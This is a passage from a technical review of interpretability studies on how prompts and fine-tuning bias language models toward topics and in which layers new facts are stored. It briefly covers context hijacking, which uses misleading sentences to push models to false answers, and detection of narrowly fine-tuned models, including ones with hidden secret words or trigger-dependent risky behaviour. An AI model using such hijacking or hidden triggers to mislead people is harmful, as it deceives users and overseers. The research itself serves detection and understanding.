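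Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with 16 attempts at each question using step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one attempt succeeded on 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They describe at least one success as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, but Calderon and colleagues test encoding with the article text and without reasoning. A single success is weaker evidence, since it may be a lucky guess. The overlap still suggests that the cue and the model's own reasoning often lead to the same answers.

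### Context that leads to a wrong answer

Context can also stop a model from recalling a fact that it otherwise recalls. Jiang and colleagues call this context hijacking. They tested it on the CounterFact dataset, which has a true and a false answer for each prompt. Before each prompt, they put a sentence that mentions the false answer, such as "Do not think of Guam" before "The Eiffel Tower is in". In GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, these sentences increased the share of prompts for which the false answer was more probable than the true one. Repeating the sentence up to five times increased this share further.

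Context also made the models more likely to answer correctly in some cases. "Do not think of Paris" had this effect, as did related words, such as "France" for "French".

Jiang and colleagues explain this with a model of latent concepts, meaning properties that words share but the text doesn't state. Every word in an artificial vocabulary is a list of yes/no concepts, such as whether it is French and whether it is a capital. To generate a context for the answer z\*, they draw words z with probability

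p(z | z\*) ∝ exp(−D(z, z\*) / β)

Here D is the number of concepts on which the two words differ, and β controls how quickly the probability falls as D grows. A one-layer transformer has to identify the answer from the words in the context, which never include the answer itself.

In their solution, attention averages all the words equally, and a matrix scores each candidate by the share of context words that differ from it in exactly one concept. They prove that the error becomes as small as desired if the context is long enough and contains no random words. One-layer transformers they trained on the task learned a similar matrix.

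An invented example with three concepts shows how such a model can be hijacked. The correct answer is 111 and the false one is 000. A context with the words 011, 101, 110 and 001 gives the correct answer a score of 0.75, because three of the four words differ from it in only one concept. The false answer scores 0.25. If we add 001, 001, 010 and 100, the scores become 0.375 and 0.625, so the false answer now scores higher, although neither answer appears in the context.

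This accounts for the influence of related words, but it explains the models' disregard for "not" only by assumption. The artificial task has no word order or grammar, so "is in Chicago" and "is not in Chicago" would differ by only one word. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma was somewhat sensitive to "not". All the models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead with such simple sentences.

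Hijacking complicates the claim that context selects known facts. The weights presumably associate "Chicago" with "city" but contain no fact that places the Eiffel Tower there, so the context selects a familiar word and produces a false statement that the model did not learn in pretraining. The index account requires the topic to select facts about the subject of the question, which hijacking does not show.

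### Choosing between the prompt and the weights

None of these experiments shows which layers are involved when context changes what a large language model recalls. Calderon and colleagues measured only answers, and Sok and colleagues measured answers and output probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also measured only the outputs of the language models, and analysed the internal workings of only their small artificial models.

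Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) intervened on individual layers in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction and a question about the capital of France. The instruction was either to ignore the context, so that the correct answer was "Paris", or to use only the context, so that it was "London". They fine-tuned the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow both instructions.

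To find the layers involved, they copied attention outputs at the last position from one prompt to another. Copying between prompts that differed only in the instruction showed which layers bring in the choice of source. Copying between prompts with the same instruction but different answers showed which layers bring in the answer itself.

| What the copied outputs changed | Layers | Relative depth |
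|---|---|---|
| Whether the model used the prompt or its weights | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 |
| The answer from the weights | 13–18, and 24 | 0.41–0.56, and 0.75 |
| The answer from the prompt | Mainly after 24 | Above 0.75 |

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the residual stream that controls the choice. They trained a vector u of length 1 at layer 16, at a relative depth of 0.5. The training objective was that swapping only the component along u between two prompts should also swap their answers. To steer the model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set this component to a fixed value c:

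h̃ = h − (u · h) u + c u

The first two terms remove the residual stream h's component along u, and the last term adds the chosen amount. The model should answer from the prompt when c = 6 and from its weights when c = −6. It gave the correct answer for both settings on 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model received written instructions instead.

The same direction worked in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on the task. With no examples in the prompt, steering produced both correct answers on 73% of the questions, far more than written instructions did. The fine-tuning therefore probably used a direction the model already had. In the base model, steering failed completely with no examples in the prompt but worked well with ten examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

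This is strong evidence that a middle layer can select an answer without storing it. The same two values of c worked for questions about many different subjects, so the direction can't contain "Paris" or "London", and later layers must get the answer from somewhere else. When Minder and colleagues copied attention outputs at the last position in just seven layers, the answer from the weights reached an average probability of 86%, compared with only 54% when they copied MLP outputs instead. This fits the recall account in which attention collects facts already retrieved at earlier positions.

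But the direction selects a source (the prompt or the weights) rather than a topic. Both "planet" and "metal" are in the weights as completions of "Mercury is a", so setting the component to "use the weights" wouldn't decide between them. In this case, the late layers also pass on information that isn't pretrained knowledge. The prompt falsely states that London is the capital of France, and attention brings "London" to the last position in the final quarter of the network. However, this requires an explicit statement, which a page that merely shares a topic with the question doesn't supply.

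The method could be applied directly to topic. An experimenter would put a page of astronomy before "Mercury is a" in one run and a page of chemistry before it in another, then train a direction that swaps "planet" and "metal". If the same direction also changed the answers for other ambiguous words, such as "Saturn", which can be a planet or a Roman god, it would have to encode more than a preference between "planet" and "metal". However, astronomy and mythology would need their own setting, because a single number can separate only subjects that lie along one line.

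## How fine-tuning can bias a model toward a topic

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts. This changes the weights, so the effects remain after the texts are gone, whereas a page of astronomy in the prompt affects the model only while the page is there. The effects of fine-tuning can also extend well beyond the facts in the texts. For example, a model that trains on a story about the colour vermilion may later use the word for the colour of sand, which the story never mentions.

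### One text and a whole theme

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this effect in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. The keywords were colours (mauve, purple, vermilion), places (Canada, Guatemala, Tajikistan), jobs (electrician, nutritionist, teacher) and foods (haggis, ramen, spaghetti). The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true facts to invented stories and strings of shuffled words. One story makes strange claims about hurricanes and ends by linking joy with vermilion.

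Each experiment inserted one new text into training on instructions or Wikipedia articles. Training updated the model's weights after each minibatch of eight examples, and the new text replaced one of the eight in 20 to 40 consecutive minibatches. Sun and colleagues then tested the model and started again with the next text, so a full set of results took 1,320 training runs.

They defined two scores:

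priming score = average over themed prompts t of P_after(keyword | t) / P_before(keyword | t)

memorisation score = P_after(keyword | c) / P_before(keyword | c)

Here c is the training text up to the keyword, and each t is a prompt on the same theme, such as an unfinished sentence about the colour of sand. "Before" and "after" refer to training on the text. If the probability of "vermilion" on a themed prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100.

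Even with a ratio of 100, the model in this example would choose a word other than the keyword 99% of the time. The score is also an average of ratios, so one prompt can dominate it. Three prompts with ratios of 100, 1 and 1 have a score of 34. Sun and colleagues therefore also let a model write short continuations, and the keyword appeared more often. For example, after training on the hurricane story, the model described polluted water as muddy brown but possibly vermilion.

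Priming was much weaker, but still present, on prompts from other themes, such as jobs or countries, so the effect largely follows the theme. However, the score covers only the keyword. It shows that this one word became more likely across the theme's contexts, but not whether other colour words, such as "mauve" and "purple", did too.

The models had already learned that "vermilion" is a colour. Fine-tuning made the word more likely wherever a colour would fit, including where it was wrong. This looks more like co-occurrence knowledge than recall of stored facts about sand or water.

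### Why surprising words spread further

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training and found that the keyword's probability in its own text best predicted priming. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while those above it caused very little. This held in all three model families, and also when the text appeared only once every 20 minibatches. Three appearances of the text were enough to reveal the pattern.

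A linear memory suggests one possible reason. If training changes a single matrix to strengthen the link between the text's context and its keyword, other prompts receive a share of that change, as with a ROME edit. The share depends on how similar their keys are to the text's key. The table assumes a share of 0.3 for prompts on the same theme and 0.1 for other themes. In each row, training raises the keyword's probability in its own text to 0.9, and the scores of all other words stay fixed. The last three columns show the factor by which the keyword's odds, p / (1 − p), increase.

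| Keyword's probability before training | In the training text | Same theme | Another theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | About 9,000 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 0.00001 | About 900,000 | 61 | 3.9 |

Fine-tuning has to change the model more to make a surprising keyword likely, so more of the change carries over to other prompts. For unlikely words, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so these factors are close to priming ratios.

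Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation and tested whether priming and memorisation grew together over the first five updates. The two grew together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The invented example also gives a gradual increase, with no abrupt change at 0.001. Larger updates may therefore explain part of the effect, but Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand its mechanism. They report no results by layer, so their study provides no evidence for or against the location claim.

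When the texts were placed in the prompt instead of being used for training, the relation between a keyword's initial probability and priming was much weaker, although it remained visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". Priming by fine-tuning and priming by context may therefore work differently, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Two ways to reduce priming

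If a keyword's low probability causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues used Gemini to rewrite the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, so that related words led up to the keyword. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and the new version called them bright red-orange before calling them vermilion. Rewriting lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts. Simpler rewrites, which kept the style and shuffled the sentences, had less effect, so the new wording alone is unlikely to explain the reduction.

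The other remedy reverses the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keeps the rest. This lowered the median priming score by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact.

But keeping only the largest 15% of the changes in PaLM 2 preserved both memorisation and priming. The largest changes are thus enough for both, but memorisation can also rely on the smaller ones, so a model can learn a text without spreading its keyword across the theme to the same extent. Counting how many of the largest changes fall in each layer would be a first step towards locating the bias.

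### Traces of a training topic in unrelated text

A topic bias in the weights should also appear in the activations, even when the model processes text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents on subjects such as cake baking. Others gave bad medical or financial advice, hid a secret word in a guessing game, or showed a preference for cats.

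They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five positions j, they calculated the average difference between the two residual streams:

δⱼ = mean(h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Averaging across texts removes most of what is specific to each one and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. All these measurements came from the middle layer, at a relative depth of 0.5. Minder, Dumas and colleagues chose this layer because they expected it to have the richest representations, so their choice isn't evidence that the bias is strongest there.

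To translate the difference into words, they used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats unrelated words in pairs and records which word the model predicts next. Another language model classified between 20% and 80% of the 20 highest-ranked words as relevant to the training subject. For one model trained on false facts about cakes, these words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Adding an enlarged version of the difference to the activations also changed what the model wrote. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

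Minder, Dumas and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask each pair of models up to five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. A similar agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activation results reached one of the two highest grades, which required specific details, for only 30% of the models. The differences therefore reveal the subject of the fine-tuning more reliably than its details.

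The details don't have to come from the difference vector either. The agent also read text that the fine-tuned model wrote with the vector added, and that model could draw on false facts in its own weights. Adding the vector to the original model would be a cleaner test. If the original model wrote about cakes but didn't give the false instructions, the vector would carry the topic without the facts.

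### How mixing in other texts weakens the traces

A model trained only on documents about cakes can predict them better if it assumes that every text is about cakes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspected that it learns this assumption instead of a rule for recognising when cakes are relevant. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

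h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P selects the component along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, but for Gemma 3 the effect was no clearer than that of control vectors. In at least two models, the constant bias therefore improves predictions on the training documents and worsens them on ordinary text, as overfitting would.

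They also trained new models on 40,000 documents with false facts and varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents greatly weakened the traces and, in Llama, almost entirely removed them. With equal numbers of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2, the grade for identifying only the subject. With twice as many web texts as documents, adding δ had little effect on what the models wrote, though in Qwen3 some relevant words could still be read from it.

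As a result, Llama learned the false facts less well. This effect was considerably smaller in Qwen3 and Gemma, so these models learned much of the content without a strong constant bias towards its topic. This suggests that the bias doesn't store most of the facts. The results are also limited in how far they apply, because chat training across many subjects left little or no trace.

### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

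Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found cases in which a single direction accounts for most of what fine-tuning does. Out-of-context reasoning means using the training data to reach conclusions that no single example states. They trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345", then tested whether it could name that city. In other tasks, the model had to describe its own attitude to risk after training on consistently risky or cautious choices, or infer a mathematical function from inputs and outputs.

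LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. One experiment placed these matrices in the MLP of a single layer and recorded the vector they added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all of the 780 pairs, the two vectors lay along nearly the same line. The matrices therefore mostly added vectors along one direction, although training could have produced a different response to each token.

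Wang and colleagues then extracted this direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector. This also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than LoRA. Vectors they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better, except in a task where the model had to behave riskily only after a trigger. In that task, the model learned the behaviour with both methods but did not report it.

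The logit lens linked the vector extracted for cautious choices to "lowering", "cautious" and similar words in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents caution and uses that representation for many purposes, and that training finds a vector that activates it. This would fit the index account well, since the vector would only activate what the model learned in pretraining.

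The claim that the trained vector adds no new content fails for the hidden city. The vector was added only at the codename, so it worked more like a name than a constant topic. It also supplies a fact absent from pretraining, that "City 12345" is Tokyo. What the model then says about Tokyo can come from pretraining. One vector can therefore carry a new association and also act as an index to old knowledge. This vector, however, represents a city's identity and not a topic.

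It is also less certain that the codename vectors activate existing representations. They usually had little in common with the difference between the activations for the real name and the codename. For functions, retraining from another random start gave a noticeably different vector, and the logit lens showed nothing interpretable.

The best layer was layer 22 for risky and cautious choices (a relative depth of about 0.5), layer 15 for Tokyo (about 0.3) and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 (about 0.04). A constant vector can thus take effect almost anywhere in the first half of the network, depending on the task.

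### The elicitation view

These results fit a broader view that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers, mainly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining and adds little knowledge. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call this the "Surface Alignment Hypothesis". They cite earlier findings that about 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant, and that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of words that determine style.

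Their own comparison covers Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changed the last layers most. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, the similarity between representations before and after fine-tuning (maximum 1) stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56, then fell to 0.94 at the end. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly changed how the model words its answers, but a small change in the middle layers could still contain a new fact.

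Zhao and colleagues suggest that new knowledge is mostly in the middle layers, partly because training only some of these layers worked best. OLMo 2 7B solved 37.5% of a set of school maths problems after LoRA training on the second fifth of its layers, compared with 28% after training on all of them. They also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B. Swapping the first or last fifth slightly lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while swapping middle layers slightly raised it.

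Neither experiment is strong evidence of stored facts. The exchanges changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, and maths problems test skill more than knowledge. As with editing, a layer convenient to train may also differ from the one ordinary training would use.

### What happens to facts the model already knows

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined known facts more directly in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and any later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The team paired true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". At each layer and position, they copied an activation from the true statement into the false one and measured how far the model's judgement moved towards "TRUE".

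The activations that mattered were in almost the same places before and after post-training. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the correlations between the maps ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the maps automatically agree wherever both models show a weak effect.

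Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations copied the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. This is evidence against the idea that post-training only selects from existing representations without changing them. But a new representation isn't necessarily a new fact, since the post-trained model might represent "Paris is in France" in a format that the base model can't use.

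Post-training also changed some directions much more than others. A probe trained on the base model to distinguish true statements from false ones was nearly as accurate on the assistant as a probe trained on the assistant itself, with a gap of at most 4 percentage points. The direction for refusing a request didn't transfer as well. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Behaviour can therefore change substantially while the places that matter for known facts stay nearly the same.

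### What would count against the elicitation view

The strictest form of the view is wrong. The models of Sun and colleagues memorised invented texts, and the vector for "City 12345" supplied an identity that pretraining hadn't. The word "mainly" allows for such examples but makes the view hard to test. A more precise version would be that the original model can give any answer the fine-tuned model can, if it gets a suitable prompt that doesn't contain the answer.

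Training a model on an invented fact could test the claim that fine-tuning only biases the model toward a topic and adds no content. To refute the claim, the fine-tuned model would have to answer questions about the fact reliably and use it as a premise, while the original model did no better than chance even when given long texts about the same subject. This result would show that fine-tuning had added content, but not that the topic bias carried that content.

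One of the false facts about cakes, that they should bake at 450 degrees, could separate the two. A bias towards baking would make "oven" and "degrees" more likely but give no reason for 450 to become more likely than 350. An experimenter could remove the constant difference δ from the fine-tuned model and check whether 450 is still more likely. If it is, the fact doesn't depend on the bias. The experimenter could also add δ to the original model. If 450 then gained on 350 only in questions about cakes, the vector would carry the new fact. If it gained just as much in questions about the temperature of a sauna, the vector would only be making 450 more likely regardless of topic, much as the hurricane story spread "vermilion".

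## Which layers hold facts learned after pretraining

If fine-tuning teaches a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees, the new fact must be somewhere in the weights that training changed. Its location affects what a topic representation could do with it. If the model retrieves the fact in its early layers, a topic representation that takes effect only in the middle layers would come too late to influence the retrieval, and could only favour some retrieved facts over others. If late layers supply the fact, the topic representation could affect the retrieval itself, but the layers that are supposed to select pretrained knowledge would then also contain knowledge from later training.

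### Stating a fact and referring to it

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught several models 40 facts about invented places. Half pair a country with its capital, such as Andoria with Copperton. The other half pair each capital with an animal it is famous for, such as Copperton with the lion. The models can't have learned these pairs in pretraining, although they had already learned what a lion is.

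The facts appear in two kinds of text. The narrative text states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The referencing text only refers to the fact, using three templates. In one template, four sentences each give a city a colour, with green for Copperton, and a fifth says that the capital of Andoria is green. To predict the last word reliably, the model has to identify Copperton as the capital and then find Copperton's colour. The other two templates are multiple-choice questions, where the model has to predict the letter next to Copperton. The colours, letters and three other cities vary at random.

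Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can learn the narrative text just by linking the words "Andoria", "capital" and "Copperton". In a referencing passage, four cities appear with Andoria, so co-occurrence within that passage doesn't single out the capital. Across the whole text, however, it does, because Copperton is in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each of the other 19 cities, if chosen evenly, is in only about 16% of them. It may matter more that the referencing text trains the model to use the fact as a step towards a colour or a letter, which is similar to the reasoning that the later tests require.

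Two ratios measure what the models learned:

comparison ratio = P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Northbridge" | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.9 with or without "not", and gives "Northbridge" 0.001. Its comparison ratio is 900 but its negation ratio is 1, which indicates co-occurrence knowledge.

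LLaMA 3 and Gemma models showed this pattern after training on the narrative text, but both ratios were high after training on the referencing text. A negation ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a fact is missing, since a model might know the fact but handle "not" badly. However, these models could process "not", because they responded to it after training on the referencing text.

### Using the facts in other questions

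Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could use what they had learned. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from LLaMA 3 8B, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Type of question | Example | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
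| Reverse | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect | Which runs faster, Copperton's famous animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-hop | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

A test with only simple questions would have found no difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues note that the multiple-choice score is uninformative if the training text contains the same multiple-choice template, so the two-hop score is better evidence. The model trained on narrative text still learned something usable, since it scored 38.8% on the two-hop questions, while guessing among the 20 animals would give 5%.

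LLaMA 3 70B, a larger model, had the same problem. Trained with LoRA, it correctly answered 35.0% of the two-hop questions after the narrative text and 91.2% after the referencing text. The gap was smaller for real facts that had recently entered Wikipedia. On multi-hop questions about these facts, LLaMA 3 8B scored 27.4% before fine-tuning, 61.3% after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text. Many of these facts were not new to the model, since it correctly answered 81.3% of the single-hop questions before fine-tuning.

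### Resetting layers to their pretrained weights

To find which layers held the facts, Zhang and colleagues reset some of the fine-tuned model's layers to their pretrained weights. They reset the first layer, then the first two, and so on until they had reset every layer, testing the model each time. They then did the same starting from the last layer.

After narrative training, the answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. After referencing training, they depended on the lowest third of the network, about the first 10 of 32 layers in LLaMA 3 8B. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third after both kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence knowledge is spread across the middle layers, while facts the model can use in reasoning are in the lowest third.

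They used this result to improve learning from narrative text. They trained a model as usual, reset everything above the lowest third of its layers, and trained it again on the same text. They reasoned that once the middle layers can predict the text as well as possible, the lower layers have no error left to learn from. Resetting the upper layers brings the error back. In LLaMA 3 8B, this raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% achieved with referencing text.

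The depth at which the model stores either kind of knowledge depends partly on which layers training can change. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained only the lowest layers from the start, and the model answered every simple question but only 40.5% of the two-hop ones. They suggest that the lower layers learn co-occurrence knowledge if no other layers can change. A new association in the lowest third of the layers may therefore not be usable for two-hop questions.

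Like other removal experiments, these resets can't fully separate storage from indexing, because the lowest third of the layers may only help later layers find the association between Copperton and the lion. Transferring weights into a model that never learned the fact can complement the resets by showing which changes are enough to produce the answer.

### Transplanting weights between models

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, transplanted weights from a fine-tuned model into its pretrained version. The choice of weights can differ at each position in the text. For example, a model can use fine-tuned weights while it processes an actor's name and pretrained weights for the rest of the sentence:

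W̃_c(t) = γ_c(t) W_c,fine-tuned + (1 − γ_c(t)) W_c,pretrained

Here W_c is one of the model's weight matrices, t is the position, and γ_c(t) is 1 if the experimenter transplants that matrix there and 0 otherwise. The transplanted weights act on whatever activations the rest of the network produces in the same run, whereas activation patching copies activations from another run.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 1.1, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B on 1,000 records about films, written as short articles and questions. The main experiment uses real actors and invented films. Each test sentence names one actor and stops just before the co-star's name. An answer counts as correct if the right token is among the five most probable, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match.

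Using the fine-tuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last position, restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except those two gave accuracy near zero. Nief and colleagues describe two routes to the answer. In "enrichment", the model adds information about the co-star while it processes the first actor's name. In "recall", it retrieves the co-star at the last position. Sometimes one route was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment route.

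The result for recall alone is more surprising. The actor's name passes only through pretrained weights, so its activations can't contain information about the new co-star. The weights at the last position must therefore supply the link between the two actors.

To find the layers responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A co-starred with B" usually can't name A when given B. They trained a "task model" on each pair in one order and a "relation model" on both orders, then tested both models on the order the task model hadn't seen. The task model had been trained on this kind of sentence but couldn't give the answer.

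At the last position, Nief and colleagues replaced the task model's feed-forward networks and attention output matrices with those of the relation model. The output matrix transforms what attention has gathered before it enters the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, replacing both in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the relation model's accuracy. Replacing only the feed-forward networks recovered less. They conclude that the feed-forward networks of the final layers extract information specific to the actor.

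### Do the late layers store the fact?

If the transplanted matrices turn the first actor's identity into the co-star's name, and no other part of the network contains that link, then the matrices store the link. Attention must first bring the actor's identity to the last position to serve as an index, but the matrices would supply the co-star's name.

The task model is an imperfect test of this because it had already seen the same pairs in the opposite order. Its weights may already link the two actors, and the transplanted layers may only make that link usable in the other direction. Nief and colleagues reduced this problem by combining weights from three models. The hybrid took only attention weights from the task model. It used the relation model's output matrices and feed-forward networks in the upper half of the layers at the last position, and the remaining weights came from the pretrained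 model. The hybrid still recovered part of the accuracy, so the late layers probably supply at least some of the new link.

These layers may store only narrow knowledge. The experiments cover single-step questions and do not test negation or combinations of two facts. Much of the training text consists of direct statements from a few templates, and such text led mostly to co-occurrence knowledge in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The link in the late layers could also be co-occurrence knowledge.

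The two routes also appeared in a less artificial test. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each. Transplanting weights at both the actor's name and the last position again restored nearly all the accuracy, but each route alone was weaker.

### Writing facts at a chosen depth

An experimenter can also train one part of the network at a time and compare how well each part learns. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LSTMem* while designing a memory system for language models. They divided the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B into three bands and trained LoRA matrices of the same total size in only the attention parts of one band at a time.

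Shi and colleagues trained the model on 19,086 question-and-answer records one at a time, taking eight training steps on each and resetting the model after every 512 records. Immediately after training on each record, they tested the model on it and checked whether the model still answered a question about an unrelated fact. All scores below are percentages, and the first two count correct tokens.

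| Trained layers | New answer, original question | New answer, reworded question | Unrelated answer retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
| 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement in recall came between the shallow and middle bands. The deepest band added only 1.7 and 3.6 points, but retention of unrelated answers fell by 18 points, even though training penalized losing the same unrelated answers that the test used. The middle band had the best combined score. Training also broke down in 3 of the 38 runs for the deepest band, compared with one run for each of the other bands.

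Few layers come after a change close to the output, so little of the model could limit the change's effect to the right question. The loss of old answers may therefore resemble the theme-wide priming that Sun and colleagues found. The accuracy scores alone can't confirm this because they don't show which wrong answers the model gave.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) added new parameters without changing the original ones. Their system groups training documents into clusters of similar content and gives each cluster its own block of extra feed-forward units. When a question arrives, a separate program finds the closest cluster and attaches that cluster's block to the language model.

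In this design, topic serves as an index. The program that chooses a block needs only to identify which documents the question resembles, and the block supplies rare facts. In a test on the atomic numbers of the elements, a model with 410 million parameters scored 70% with its full memory and 20% when the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of it. Topic-based lookup can therefore work well when engineers build it into a model, but ordinary transformers may not organise their knowledge this way.

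To compare depths, Pouransari and colleagues used a smaller model with 35 layers and 160 million parameters. They placed the same amount of memory in the first, middle or last ten layers, or spread it across all 35 layers, and kept the original weights fixed. Both scores in the table are percentages, and the specific-knowledge score is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Position of the memory | Atomic numbers | Specific knowledge |
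|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.7 | 34.1 |
| First ten layers | 2.5 | 34.9 |
| Middle ten layers | 1.7 | 35.4 |
| Last ten layers | 20.3 | 36.8 |
| All layers | 14.4 | 36.8 |

With 118 elements, 1.7% is two correct answers and 20.3% is 24. Pouransari and colleagues ran the comparison because Meng and colleagues had traced factual knowledge to the middle layers. But memory in those layers didn't help with atomic numbers at all. These are mostly facts that appear too rarely in training for a small model to retain. They aren't strictly new, since the original model was trained on the same collection of web documents.

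### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues let training change every layer and then removed some of the changes, so their results concern where unrestricted training puts a fact. Shi, Pouransari and their colleagues changed only one part of the network, so they measured where a fact is easy to add. These places can differ. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing a fact poorly predicts where an edit will work.

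Adding information to early layers is harder when the later layers can't adapt, because it has to pass through many layers that were trained without it and may weaken it or fail to use it. Information from the last layers reaches the output almost directly. The poor results for early memory are therefore weak evidence that early layers don't hold facts. The amount and type of training also matter. Zhang and colleagues got perfect simple recall from the lowest layers alone, but they trained all the weights in those layers and repeated the text several times. Shi and colleagues changed only attention and trained on each record for eight steps.

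The studies also measured different abilities. Completing "The atomic number of magnesium is" or answering a reworded question requires only direct recall, which Zhang and colleagues found in the middle layers after narrative training. Their claim about the lowest third concerns facts that a model can use for more than recall. Such facts plausibly need to be available early. To name the famous animal of Andoria's capital, the model first has to find "Copperton" and then look up the lion. If "Copperton" appears only in the last layers, no layers remain for the second step. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Pouransari and colleagues compared layer depths on two-hop questions about new facts, so their results don't contradict this part of the claim.

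A model may hold the same fact twice, which could also explain the conflict with Nief and colleagues. Suppose early layers and late layers each add 3 to the score of the correct co-star, for a total of 6, and the best wrong answer scores 2. Resetting either group of layers leaves the correct answer with 3, which still wins, so neither group would appear necessary. Transplanting either group into a pretrained model also gives 3, so either would appear sufficient. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues could have missed a second copy of a fact in the late layers when they reset layers from the top down.

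None of the three later studies compared narrative with referencing text. They show that other layers can hold new associations, but they don't test whether co-occurrence knowledge and usable facts are stored at different depths.

Similar disagreements predate these studies. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) noted that other researchers had variously placed facts in the lower, middle and final layers. Dankers and Titov studied wrong labels, a simpler kind of memorised content. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a film review, after randomly changing 15% of the labels. They then either replaced some layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels or retrained some layers on correct examples.

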